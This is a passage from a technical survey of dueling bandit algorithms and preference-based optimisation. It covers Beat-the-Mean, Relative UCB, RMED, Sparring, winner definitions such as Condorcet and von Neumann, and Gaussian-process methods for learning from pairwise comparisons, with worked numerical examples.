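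The table has no margins of error. If A's true lead over D were 6 points instead of 4, the violation for A, B and D would disappear. An error of 2 points is quite possible unless an experiment has thousands of queries, so the table is only suggestive evidence against strong transitivity in search. The older experiments on human choice also give reasons to doubt the condition, so an algorithm that depends on it is risky even if the violation in the table is not real.

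### Beat-the-Mean

In the same paper, Yue and Joachims proposed the Beat-the-Mean algorithm, which does not need strong transitivity. It estimates how often each arm beats an opponent drawn at random from the remaining arms, instead of requiring arms to beat a single candidate.

In each step, the algorithm takes the arm with the fewest duels, draws an opponent (possibly the same arm), and records whether the chosen arm won. When the arm with the lowest share of wins is clearly behind the one with the highest, the algorithm removes it. It also deletes every recorded duel against the removed arm, because otherwise the remaining arms that had met this weak opponent more often would have inflated shares of wins. This continues until one arm is left, which then duels itself.

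With the arXiv.org preferences, the true averages at the start are:

| Ranker | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating a random opponent | 56.0% | 54.0% | 50.2% | 48.3% | 46.2% | 45.3% |

F is the most likely to be removed first. Without F, A's average drops to 55.0% and E's to 45.2%, so E is probably next. The close result between A and D has little effect, because it is only one of the results in each average.

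A runner-up can have a higher average than the best arm if it loses to it narrowly and beats the other arms by more. The algorithm removes only the arm with the lowest average, so the best arm stays in as long as it is never last. Under the triangle inequality, the best arm's average exceeds the worst arm's by at least its lead in a direct duel between the two. The arXiv.org figures violate the inequality, but A's average still exceeds F's by 10.7 points, just under its direct lead of 11, so the violation would do little harm here.

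The regret of Beat-the-Mean is, with high probability, at most of order

γ⁷ · (K/ε) · log T.

If γ is 1, the bound matches the rate for Interleaved Filter, but it is stronger because it limits the regret of almost every run, not just the average. If γ is 1.5, the factor γ⁷ is about 17, though Yue and Joachims suspected that this was mostly due to a loose proof. The learner also has to choose γ in advance. Choosing 1.5 makes the confidence intervals 6.75 times as wide as the ones that suffice for γ = 1, so it takes about 46 times as many duels to shrink them to the same width.

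They compared the two algorithms in simulations with up to 500 arms and 10 billion steps. When strong transitivity held, the average regret of both grew in proportion to the number of arms, but Interleaved Filter's regret varied much more between runs because an unlucky first candidate can greatly increase it.

To break strong transitivity, Yue and Joachims set γ to 1.3 and made every arm except the best beat the next one down 63% of the time and arms further down 60% of the time. Interleaved Filter then tended to replace its candidate with the next one up, so it went through many mediocre candidates. Its regret grew faster than the number of arms, while Beat-the-Mean's still grew in proportion to it. Yue and Joachims designed this pattern of win rates to expose the weakness, and the arXiv.org table gives no evidence that real rankers follow it so neatly. The simulations therefore don't show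 how often Interleaved Filter would fail this badly.

### Why gradient descent by duels lost ground

For almost a decade, most researchers who wanted search engines to learn directly from their users built on Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, and many tried to make it faster. *Efficient Exploration of Gradient Space for Online Learning to Rank* (2018) notes that testing one random direction at a time limits how fast the algorithm learns, and describes earlier extensions that test several at once. These extensions sped up learning but did not seem to produce better rankings in the end.

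In *Differentiable Unbiased Online Learning to Rank*, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2018) abandoned duels between rankers. Their method, Pairwise Differentiable Gradient Descent, uses clicks to compare individual pages, much as Joachims did in 2002. It draws each list at random from a Plackett–Luce model, so pages with high scores usually come first. Unlike Joachims's rule, it also infers that the user prefers a clicked page to the first unclicked page below it. It then changes the weights to make the preferred page more likely to rank above the other.

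Pages near the top get more clicks, so the method has to correct for position. Suppose it puts page i above page j nine times out of ten, with the rest of the list unchanged. A preference for i inferred from the usual order gets a weight of 0.1, and a preference for j inferred from the reversed order gets a weight of 0.9. If the pages are equally good, the first kind of preference is inferred nine times as often but counts a ninth as much, so the two cancel.

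*Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) compared the two methods on three commercial search datasets, with a million simulated queries per run. "Perfect" users looked at every result and never clicked on an irrelevant page. "Almost random" users often missed lower results and clicked on 40% of the irrelevant pages they saw and 60% of the most relevant ones. The table shows the final NDCG for the top ten results.

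| Method and feedback | Yahoo! | Microsoft | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duels, perfect users | 0.730 | 0.426 | 0.554 |
| Duels, almost random users | 0.692 | 0.320 | 0.422 |
| Duels, winner decided by true NDCG | 0.744 | 0.438 | 0.584 |
| Page comparisons, perfect users | 0.752 | 0.442 | 0.592 |
| Page comparisons, almost random users | 0.729 | 0.424 | 0.570 |

Page comparisons with almost random users did about as well as duels with perfect users. Even when the researchers decided each duel by the true quality of the two rankings for that query, duels did slightly worse than page comparisons with perfect users, so better interleaving alone would not have closed the gap. In the 2018 experiments, page comparisons also gave users better results during training, which regret is supposed to measure. All of this evidence comes from simulations, and Oosterhuis and de Rijke called for tests with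 real users.

They had no theoretical explanation for the difference, but it is probably partly because the methods get different amounts of information from each query. A duel gives one answer about one random direction, and in a space of 367 weights, a random direction typically has about 5% of its length along the direction of fastest improvement. A click can give several comparisons between pages, and the features of those pages show which weights to change. Page comparisons also let the search engine experiment less on queries where it is already confident, while the dueling method always tests challengers at the same distance from the current weights.

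The older method had a proven limit on its regret and the newer one didn't, but Oosterhuis and de Rijke showed that the proof doesn't apply to ordinary linear rankers. The proof assumes that only one set of weights is best, but doubling all the weights leaves every ranking unchanged, so there are infinitely many best sets. It also assumes that utility changes smoothly with the weights. This can't be true, because shrinking the weights of two different rankers towards zero brings them arbitrarily close together without changing the difference in quality. Yue and Joachims had avoided the scaling problem in their web search test by fixing the length of the weight vector, but the permitted weights then formed the surface of a sphere, which violates another of the proof's assumptions.

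A learner can use comparisons between pages only if it can inspect and adjust how the rankers score each page. A company choosing among six finished rankers cannot do this, so it still needs an algorithm for duels between whole rankers.

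## Dueling bandits when preferences do not form an order, 2013 to today

Interleaved Filter and Beat-the-Mean assume that the options have a true order, but real preferences may not have one. In *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015), Komiyama, Honda and colleagues used data on the sushi preferences of 5,000 Japanese people. For each pair of the 16 most popular types, they calculated the share of people who preferred one to the other. These shares do not fit any order, yet mildly fatty tuna beats each of the other 15 types. Since 2013, most work on dueling bandits has looked for an option that beats every other, or for a substitute when there isn't one.

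### Four definitions of the best option

An option that beats every other option in more than half of their comparisons is a Condorcet winner, a term from the theory of voting. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time, A beats C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Options beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 | 2 |
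| B | 49% | – | 99% | 0.74 | 1 |
| C | 49% | 1% | – | 0.25 | 0 |

A is the Condorcet winner, but it beats B only 51% of the time. B has the highest Borda score because it beats a random opponent 74% of the time, the average of 49% and 99%.

A Copeland winner is an option that beats the largest number of others, by any margin. In this example it is A again. A Condorcet winner is always the only Copeland winner. When there is no Condorcet winner, there is still at least one Copeland winner, and there may be several.

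*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposed the von Neumann winner, a random mixture of options that no single option beats more than half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture consists of that option alone, which is A in this example.

The Bradley–Terry model ranks the options in the same order as the Borda score. Suppose a learner compares each pair 100 times and the results match the probabilities exactly. A wins 102 comparisons, B wins 148 and C wins 50. The best-fitting strengths are 1.00 for A, 2.00 for B and 0.46 for C. The model therefore predicts that B will beat A 67% of the time, although B won only 49 of their 100 comparisons.

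A Bradley–Terry model ranks options in Borda order whenever the learner compares all pairs equally often. A stronger option then has more expected wins than a weaker one, and the fit matches expected wins to actual ones, so the fitted strengths follow the win totals. The two rankings can differ when the learner compares some pairs more often than others. If it compares A with B 10,000 times, and each of them with C only 100 times, the fit puts A slightly ahead. The option that the model ranks first can therefore depend on how often the learner compared each pair, even if it compared every pair many times.

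### Cycles and mixtures

Rock, paper and scissors have no Condorcet winner, and all three tie on Borda score and on the number of options beaten. A player who always chooses rock will lose to anyone who chooses paper. A player who picks each option a third of the time wins half the time against any choice, counting a draw as half a win. That mixture is the von Neumann winner. In general, it is a set of weights w that add up to 1 and satisfy

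Σ w(a) · P(a,b) ≥ 1/2 for every option b,

where the sum runs over all options a and P(b,b) is 1/2.

If the options in a cycle beat each other by different margins, the von Neumann winner gives them different weights. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. The von Neumann winner then chooses A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Against B, for example, its chance of winning is 60%/3 + 50%/2 + 30%/6 = 50%. B gets the most weight because it does well against C, the only option that beats A.

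A von Neumann winner always exists because it is a best way to play a simple game. Two players each secretly pick an option, and whoever picked the winner of the duel scores a point. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that each player has a best way to play if they may choose at random. The rules are the same for both players, so neither has an advantage when both play as well as possible.

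It is less clear how often learners need such mixtures in practice. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, simulated interleaving experiments with 64 search rankers. Over 97% of the possible sets of each size they considered had a Condorcet winner, but complete orders rapidly became rare as the sets grew. Dudík and colleagues used a different collection of 136 rankers and simulated users looking for general information on a broad topic. In their simulations, Condorcet winners also became rare as the number of rankers grew. Assuming that a Condorcet winner exists therefore seems safer with a handful of options than with a hundred. The mixtures were still simple, since no von Neumann winner in over a million sets used more than five rankers, and the great majority used one or three.

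### Relative UCB

Zoghi and colleagues designed Relative UCB, an algorithm that assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. It adapts the upper confidence bound (UCB) method for ordinary bandits. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, with larger bonuses for arms it has tried less, and pulls the arm with the highest total.

Relative UCB does this for pairs. Let w(i,j) be the number of times arm i has beaten arm j, and n(i,j) the number of duels between them. At duel number t, the optimistic estimate of i's chance of beating j is

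u(i,j) = w(i,j)/n(i,j) + √(α · ln t / n(i,j)),

where α is a fixed number above 1/2. An arm's estimate against itself is always 1/2, and pairs that have never met get a high value. For each duel, the algorithm does the following:

1. List every arm whose optimistic estimate is at least 1/2 against all the others. These arms could still be the Condorcet winner.
2. Pick one of them at random as the champion. If the list is empty, pick any arm.
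3. Choose as challenger the arm with the highest optimistic estimate against the champion, including the champion itself.
4. Hold the duel and record the winner.

Suppose there are three arms, A, B and C, and the algorithm has run 2,000 duels with α set to 0.51. A has beaten B in 520 of their 1,000 duels, so B's optimistic estimate against A is 0.48 + 0.06, or 0.54. C has beaten A in 100 of their 400 duels, so its estimate against A is 0.25 + 0.10, or 0.35, which is too low for C to be the champion. If A is the champion, the challenger is B, because B's 0.54 is higher than C's 0.35 and A's 0.50 against itself. A will duel itself only after B's estimate also falls below 1/2.

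Unlike Interleaved Filter, Relative UCB doesn't need to know the number of duels T in advance, because it never permanently drops an arm. The bonus contains ln t, so it grows slowly for pairs that aren't dueling, and an arm that lost early duels by chance is eventually tried again.

Relative UCB also doesn't need Beat-the-Mean's slack factor γ. Zoghi and colleagues calculated that γ would have to be 4.85, 11.6 and 47.3 for the sets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers in their tests. Beat-the-Mean's bound contains γ⁷, which is about 500 billion for the 64 rankers. If γ is set too low, the algorithm may settle on the arm with the highest Borda score instead of the Condorcet winner.

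Relative UCB's guarantee limits how often two inferior arms can duel each other. With 16 arms and α = 1, if both lose to the best arm by at least 5 percentage points, they will duel at most about 22,000 times in the first million duels, with 95% confidence. But Zoghi and colleagues ran their experiments with α = 0.51, which makes the bonuses smaller. At that setting, the guarantee is not useful until after roughly 10^271 duels, so the theorem does not explain the good results in those experiments.

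The 2013 bound on total regret grows as K² log T for K arms and T duels, because it allows for many duels between every pair. In 2014 the researchers added a randomised step to the choice of champion and reduced the bound's growth to K log T.

### The cheapest way to rule an option out

Komiyama and colleagues worked out how low the regret can go. To rule out an arm i, an algorithm has to compare it with some arm j that beats it. If j wins with probability p, this takes about ln T / d(p) duels, where

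d(p) = p · ln(2p) + (1 − p) · ln(2(1 − p))

measures how easy it is to tell p from 1/2. The value of d is 0.0002 when p is 51%, and 0.64 when p is 99%.

Suppose an algorithm will run a million duels between A, B and C from the first example. Ruling out C takes about 69,000 duels against A but only 22 against B. Each duel between C and B has twice the regret of one between C and A, because neither is the best arm, but the total regret is still far lower. Ruling out B still takes about 69,000 duels, because only A beats it.

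For large T, the minimum regret is the sum, over all inferior arms, of the least regret needed to rule each one out. Komiyama and colleagues proved that assuming the arms have an order does not reduce the part of this minimum that grows with log T.

Their algorithm, Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED), totals the evidence against each arm. For every opponent that is ahead of the arm so far, RMED multiplies the number of duels between the two by d of the opponent's share of wins, then adds up the results. The arm with the lowest total is the most likely Condorcet winner. Other arms keep getting duels as long as their totals are not too far above the lowest.

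The simplest version, RMED1, usually compares an arm with the most likely winner. Another version, RMED2, estimates which opponent would rule the arm out with the least regret. Komiyama and colleagues proved that a variant of RMED2 reaches the minimum regret for large T, but this variant requires T to be known in advance.

### Copeland winners and Thompson sampling

RMED and Relative UCB have no guarantee without a Condorcet winner. In 2015, Zoghi, Zohar Karnin, Shimon Whiteson and Maarten de Rijke published two algorithms that look for a Copeland winner instead, one for small numbers of arms and one for larger numbers. The first makes optimistic estimates of how many opponents each arm beats and tries to rule out arms that have lost too often. Both have K log T bounds, though the bounds get worse when there are many Copeland winners or when many arms beat them.

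Huasen Wu and Xin Liu's Double Thompson Sampling (2016) uses random draws in place of fixed bonuses. For each pair of arms, it keeps a probability distribution over the chance that one beats the other, and this distribution narrows as results come in. It draws a value for every pair and picks the arm that beats the most others in that draw. It then draws again to find the strongest challenger to that arm. An arm with few comparisons sometimes gets a high draw, so the algorithm keeps exploring it.

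The table shows how the regret bounds grow with the number of arms K and duels T. It leaves out the gaps between arms, which also affect every bound.

| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Growth of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter (2009) | Order, strong transitivity, triangle inequality | K log T |
| Beat-the-Mean (2011) | Order, relaxed transitivity, triangle inequality | γ⁷ K log T |
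| Relative UCB (2013) | Condorcet winner | K² log T, later K log T |
| RMED (2015) | Condorcet winner | K log T, with the lowest possible constant |
| Copeland algorithms (2015) | No exact ties | K log T |
| Double Thompson Sampling (2016) | No exact ties | K² log T |
| Double Thompson Sampling, simplified | Condorcet winner | K log T + K² log log T |

Several of these bounds also include start-up terms that don't grow with T. RMED1, for example, begins by comparing every pair once, which takes 4,950 duels for 100 arms.

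### Two ordinary bandits playing each other

Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, asked whether dueling bandits needed special algorithms. Their simplest method, Sparring, runs two ordinary bandit algorithms, one to pick the left option and the other to pick the right. The algorithm that picked the winner receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. Each algorithm maximizes its own reward, which should lead both to the best option.

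The analysis assumes that each option has a utility between 0 and 1, and that

P(a,b) = (1 + u(a) − u(b)) / 2.

If the right-hand player always chose the same option, the left-hand player would face an ordinary bandit problem. Each option's average payout would be half its utility plus a constant, so the best option would also have the highest payout. But the right-hand player is learning too, so the payouts keep changing. Ailon and colleagues could not rule out the two players getting stuck on inferior options. They conjectured but did not prove that Sparring's regret is low when the preferences are fixed.

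They proved bounds for two other methods that avoid this problem. In Doubler, one player learns and the other picks at random from the options the learner chose in the previous period. Each period is twice as long as the last. With UCB as the learner, regret grows as (log T)². MultiSBM runs a separate bandit algorithm for each possible opponent. The right-hand option from one duel becomes the left-hand option in the next, and the algorithm assigned to that option chooses its opponent. For large T, its regret grows as log T and is comparable to that of ordinary UCB.

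In 2022, Aadirupa Saha and Pierre Gaillard proved a log T bound for a method like Sparring that uses bandit algorithms designed for changing payouts. Their proof requires a Condorcet winner but no utilities.

### Tests with simulated users

In Zoghi and colleagues' simulations of up to 4.5 million duels, Relative UCB had 5 to 10 times less regret in the long run than Condorcet SAVAGE, a 2013 algorithm that compares random pairs and drops an arm once another clearly beats it. Ailon and colleagues compared Sparring with Interleaved Filter, Beat-the-Mean and their two other methods in 16 simulated settings with six arms each. Sparring did best in all of them, but the comparison did not include Relative UCB. When Komiyama and colleagues tested both, Relative UCB did better than Sparring. RMED1 had less than half of Relative UCB's regret on every dataset except one, which Komiyama and colleagues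 had designed so that comparing arms with the Condorcet winner was inefficient. RMED2 did much better on that dataset. *Dueling Bandits* (2022) presented a revised MultiSBM that roughly halved the original's regret in simulations.

None of these experiments let an algorithm learn from live users. Zoghi and colleagues generated clicks with a model of user behaviour, based on human judgments of which pages were relevant. Komiyama and colleagues included two datasets based on real choices, the sushi preferences and the interleaving results from arXiv.org, but their program drew each answer at random from fixed probabilities. Simulation is a fair way to compare algorithms when preferences stay the same and answers are independent, but it can't show what happens when users' tastes change or when people stop using a search engine after a few bad results.

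### Duels that depend on the user

A student and a doctor searching for the same disease may need different rankings. In Dudík and colleagues' version of the problem, the learner first sees a context, which is some information about the user and the query. A policy is a rule that picks an option for each context, and one policy beats another if its choices win more than half the time across all users. The goal is to do at least as well as the best policy in a given set.

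Treating each policy as an arm would be hopeless for large sets, because the usual bounds grow at least in proportion to the number of arms. Dudík and colleagues instead used the Sparring idea with two copies of Exp4.P, a bandit algorithm that learns which of many policies to follow. Each duel gives it information about every policy that would have made the same choice. With N policies and K options, the regret is at most of order

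√(K · T · ln(N/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million policies, ten options, a million duels and 95% confidence, this is about 13,000, ignoring constants. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences.

When preferences contain a cycle, the two copies may never settle on a single policy. If one favours rock, the other learns to choose paper, and the first then moves to scissors. But when the contexts and preferences come from a fixed distribution, the average of one copy's choices over many duels approaches a von Neumann winner. Researchers later also used this target in training language models.

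Exp4.P has to keep a weight for every policy, which is impractical for very large sets of policies. Dudík and colleagues also gave two algorithms that search the policies with standard classification software. These need far less memory, but their regret bounds grow as T^(2/3), which comes to about 120,000 in the same example.

### Which winner to look for

Zoghi and colleagues prefer the Condorcet winner because most users would choose it over any alternative. If a search engine used B from the first example, 51% of users would rather have A, and they wouldn't care how well B did against C. Finding a Condorcet winner also takes relatively few comparisons, since the algorithm can rule out any option that clearly loses to one other.

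But the Condorcet winner doesn't depend on the size of the margins. Suppose C is the recipe that a food company sells now. If the company replaces C with A, 49% of customers will prefer the old recipe, compared with only 1% if it replaces C with B. This is a good reason to choose the option with the highest Borda score. However, B's lead depends on C being one of the options. Without C, A has the higher score, 0.51 against 0.49, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

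Borda winners also take longer to learn. To measure an option's score, the learner has to compare it with weak opponents, which users also see. If the learner uses N duels for this, the regret from those duels grows in proportion to N, and the remaining error in the scores is about 1/√N. Over T duels, that error can add regret of T/√N. The total is smallest when N is around T^(2/3), so the regret is of that order too. In 2021, Saha, Tomer Koren and Yishay Mansour proved that when preferences among K options can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can do better than K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), and gave one that matches this apart from logarithmic factors. Algorithms that compete with the best fixed option in direct duels can achieve √(KT) in the same setting. With ten options and a million duels, these figures are about 22,000 and 3,200, ignoring constants.

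If preferences are fixed and the best option has a clear lead, Borda regret can also grow as log T. It is then proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the lead in Borda score. The best bounds for Condorcet winners are instead proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the lead in direct duels.

A Copeland winner always exists and is usually a single option, which is simpler to use than a mixture. However, a win rate of 50.1% counts as much as one of 99%, and it can take on the order of a million duels to determine the winner of the closer pair. Adding a copy of an option can also change the Copeland winner. With a second rock in rock, paper and scissors, paper beats two options while the others beat one each, so paper becomes the only Copeland winner and also gets the highest Borda score. This matters when the options are policies, since many policies may behave identically.

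The von Neumann winner isn't affected in this way, because the two rocks share a third of the weight. It is also the only one of the four that always exists and never loses to any single option on average. Its main disadvantage is that users with the same query may get different results, and one of those results may be an option that most of them like less than another. If there is a Condorcet winner, the size of the margins has no effect on the von Neumann winner either.

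### Preferences that change

Relative UCB weighs every past duel equally, so if users' preferences change after a million duels, it can take a very long time to adapt. Researchers studying this problem measure regret against whichever option is best at the time. In 2022, Saha and Shubham Gupta showed that if the preferences change S times, the regret can be kept to about √(S·K·T), ignoring logarithmic factors.

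Ideally, an algorithm should react only to changes that leave no option safe to keep using, without needing to know how many such changes there will be. Joe Suk and Arpit Agarwal showed in 2023 that no algorithm can achieve the corresponding bound if the only assumption is that a Condorcet winner exists, or that preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. An algorithm can achieve it if preferences satisfy both strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality, the same two conditions that Interleaved Filter required.

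### Linear and neural utilities

Other recent work deals with sets of options too large to try one by one. Like Joachims's ranking support vector machine, these methods calculate an option's utility from its features. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) reviews methods that use the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of features or a neural network as the utility function. With d features, the regret bounds for weighted sums are typically of order κ · d · √T. Bounds for very wide neural networks have a similar form, with a measure of the network's effective complexity in place of d.

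The factor κ is one divided by the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible difference in utility, where the curve is flattest. If utilities range from −5 to 5, that difference is 10 and κ is about 22,000. With ten features and a million duels, the bound would be about 220 million, although the regret can't exceed 10 million.

Such bounds are probably far too pessimistic. A good learner soon stops holding duels between excellent and terrible options, where the logistic curve is flattest. Later on, it mostly compares options of similar utility, where the curve is steepest. Ben Yahmed and colleagues proposed an algorithm, GINOP, whose regret bound reflects this. It chooses both options together, by maximising

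f(x) + f(x′) + ω(x,x′).

Here f is the current estimate of the utility function, and ω measures how much the difference in utility between x and x′ varies across the utility functions that still fit the data. The sum is high when both options seem good and their order is uncertain. Since ω is zero when x and x′ are the same, the sum favors comparing different options until the algorithm has learned enough.

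The main term of the bound grows as √T without the factor κ, which remains only in a lower-order term. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. This describes long-run regret, and the term with κ could still be large in a short experiment. The result covers a wide range of utility functions, including ones that are not weighted sums of features. But it holds only if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so it doesn't apply to cycles, or even to A, B and C in the first example.

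## Optimising designs and robot motion by asking for preferences, 2005 to today

People often tune continuous settings, such as the shininess of a surface in an animated film, the step length of a walking robot or the current in a nerve stimulator. These settings have infinitely many possible values, and often no instrument can measure which is best. An artist may not know what many of the controls in a graphics program do, but can easily say which of two images looks more like brushed metal.

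Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent also searches continuous settings, but its web search test used 10 million comparisons. One person will answer only a few dozen, so the learner has to use each answer to draw conclusions about settings the person has never tried.

### A smooth prior over utility

In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005), Chu and Ghahramani assumed that similar settings have similar utilities. Their model starts from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole utility curves. It makes the utilities of any group of settings jointly normal, with correlations that depend on how far apart the settings are. One simple choice is

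K(x,x′) = exp(−(κ/2) · (x − x′)²),

where κ controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Before any answers arrive, every setting has an expected utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Like Thurstone's Case V, the model uses the cumulative normal curve Φ (the probit link):

P(a,b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / (√2 · σ)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the person's impressions of an option.

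The learner then applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of utility curves under which the observed answers are likely. The resulting distribution, the posterior, has no simple formula, so Chu and Ghahramani approximated it with a normal distribution centred on the most probable utilities, with a spread that matches the posterior's curvature at that peak. The peak is easy to find because the posterior has only one.

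### How one answer affects untested settings

Suppose a motorised exoskeleton moves its wearer's legs in steps of 8 to 18 centimetres. With κ set to 0.25, settings 2 cm apart have a correlation of 0.61, and settings 4 cm apart have a correlation of 0.14. Let σ be 0.5. The wearer tries 10 cm and 14 cm and prefers 14 cm. Chu and Ghahramani's method then gives these estimates:

| Step length | 8 cm | 10 cm | 12 cm | 14 cm | 16 cm | 18 cm |
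|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated utility | −0.24 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The estimate for 16 cm rises because 16 is close to 14, and the estimate for 8 cm falls because 8 is close to 10. At 12 cm the two effects cancel. The chance that the wearer would prefer 15 cm to 9 cm rises from 50% to 71%, although they have tried neither. The exact chance, which can be calculated when there is only a single answer, is 75%, so the approximation is slightly too low here.

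Some of these conclusions come mostly from the prior. The model now gives 15 cm a 59% chance of being preferred to 18 cm, only because 18 cm is too far from 14 cm to share much of the increase in 14 cm's estimated value. If the wearer generally prefers longer steps, this prediction is wrong, and the learner will need more answers to correct it.

### Expected improvement

A learner that wants the best setting doesn't need an accurate utility curve everywhere. In *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (2007), Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh used this to choose questions for people designing materials in computer graphics. Their method shows the setting with the highest estimated utility so far, μ*, next to the setting x with the largest expected improvement on it. In its usual form, this is

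EI(x) = (μ(x) − μ*) · Φ(d) + s(x) · φ(d), where d = (μ(x) − μ*) / s(x).

Here μ(x) is the estimated utility of x, s(x) is its standard deviation, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. A setting scores well if its estimate is high or very uncertain. Brochu and colleagues first tried to fit the parameters of the Gaussian process to the answers, as Chu and Ghahramani had done, but they had too few answers, so they set the parameters by hand.

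They tested the method on five people, who had to find a given target image among 38 materials by repeatedly choosing whichever of two images looked more like it. Expected improvement needed 8.6 clicks on average over 50 trials. Showing the material with the most uncertain utility took 17.9, and a method that spread its choices evenly over the settings took 18.4. Going through the 38 images in random order would take about 19, so the other two methods hardly helped. The people were matching a given picture, though, which is probably easier to do consistently than following their own taste.

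In simulations with six settings, 50 questions weren't enough for expected improvement to find the best combination. Brochu and colleagues thought that asking a real user more than 50 questions would be unacceptable.

Expected improvement can also lead to very poor questions, because the formula treats μ* as a known number. In the exoskeleton example, expected improvement is highest at about 14.4 cm, so the learner would ask the wearer to compare 14.4 cm with 14 cm, and the answer would be nearly random. A corrected version, bivariate expected improvement, uses the uncertainty about the difference between the two utilities and would choose 18 cm instead.

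*Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021) compared nine ways of choosing pairs in simulations with 80 questions each. The bivariate version of expected improvement came third, while the ordinary version did only slightly better than random choice, probably because it often paired a setting with itself. Brochu and colleagues' user study may have hidden this problem because its 38 materials were all distinct. In 2023, Raul Astudillo and colleagues proved that expected improvement can fail to approach the best setting however many questions the learner asks. They proposed choosing the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility, which favours pairs of promising but different settings.

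### Dueling Thompson sampling

González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, used random draws to keep the learner from settling too early. Their Gaussian process describes the outcomes of duels, so its input is a pair of settings. For each question, the learner does the following:

1. Draw one possible set of preference probabilities from the posterior, and choose the setting with the highest Borda score under it.
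2. Choose as its opponent the setting whose chance of beating it is most uncertain under the full posterior.

Uncertainty about the probability of winning is different from uncertainty about the result of a duel. If two settings are equally good, each wins with probability 1/2, so the result of any one duel remains unpredictable. But after enough duels the learner will have an accurate estimate of that probability, and it will stop comparing the two.

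González and colleagues tested this on four standard mathematical functions with one or two inputs, using simulated answers. Over 200 duels, their method consistently did better than expected improvement and random choice. In one test, on a grid of about 900 settings, they also compared it with Sparring, which runs two bandit algorithms against each other. Sparring was still approaching the best setting after thousands of duels because it treats every setting as unrelated to its neighbours.

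Thompson sampling did less well in the 2021 comparison, where González and colleagues' method came fourth. One of the methods ahead of it pairs the current favourite with the challenger whose chance of beating it is most uncertain. That method picks the challenger as in the second step above, but picks the favourite using the best estimate instead of a random draw. The rankings evidently depend on the test functions and the number of questions, so simulations give no strong reason to prefer either method for real users.

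### Information gain

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, chose the question whose answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty the most. Let p be the probability that the person picks the left option under one possible utility function, and let p̄ be the average of p over all the utility functions the learner still considers possible, weighted by their probability. The expected information gain, in bits, is

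h(p̄) − average of h(p), where h(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

The function h measures how unpredictable an answer is, from 0 when p is 0 or 1 to 1 when p is 1/2. The first term is large when the learner can't predict the answer. The second is large when even someone who knew the person's utilities exactly couldn't predict it. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer confidently but whose answer the learner can't predict.

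### Why volume removal asks questions that nobody can answer

People can find it hard to demonstrate how a robot arm with many joints should move, or how a car should make an aggressive manoeuvre. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues asked them to compare trajectories instead. They modelled a trajectory's utility as a weighted sum of features, such as the car's speed and its distance from other cars, with weights that the learner must find. After each answer, the learner multiplies the probability of each possible set of weights by how likely that answer would be if those weights were correct. This removes some of the probability, or "volume", and the learner chooses the pair of trajectories expected to remove the most. In a simulated driving task, this found the right weights faster than methods that did not choose their questions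 or did not generate new trajectories for them. Sadigh and colleagues also tested the method with people.

With p̄ defined as before, the expected volume removed is

1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)².

Its maximum is 1/2, when p̄ is 1/2. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) noticed that two identical trajectories always reach this maximum. Each answer has a 50% chance under every set of weights, so either one halves the probability of every set. This halves the total volume but leaves the relative probabilities unchanged, so the learner learns nothing.

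They gave the example of a household robot that wants to know how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the user's ideal. Volume removal would ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Suppose that the utility of a speed falls by 1 for every metre per second between it and the ideal, and that the link function is logistic. The table compares this question with one about 2 and 8 metres per second:

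| Question | Expected volume removed | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 0.50 | 0.007 bits |
| 2 or 8 m/s | 0.50 | 0.76 bits |

Both questions test whether the ideal speed is above or below 5. But with 4.9 and 5.1, even a user whose ideal is 1 metre per second would choose the faster speed 45% of the time. The information gain is therefore about 100 times higher for the second question, without any extra term for how easy a question is.

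Bıyık and colleagues attributed the success of volume removal in earlier experiments to imperfect optimisation. The search for the best pair usually stops at a local maximum, and pairs found there can be more informative than the pair at the true maximum. They also let people answer "about equal", which stops identical pairs from being the best choice for volume removal. They set up their simulations so that someone comparing identical trajectories would give this answer 46% of the time. Information gain still learned faster than volume removal, with or without the "about equal" option.

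The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop. If each question carries a penalty in bits, the robot should stop as soon as no question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty. Later questions can't be expected to gain more than the best one available now, so continuing would not be worthwhile in the long run either.

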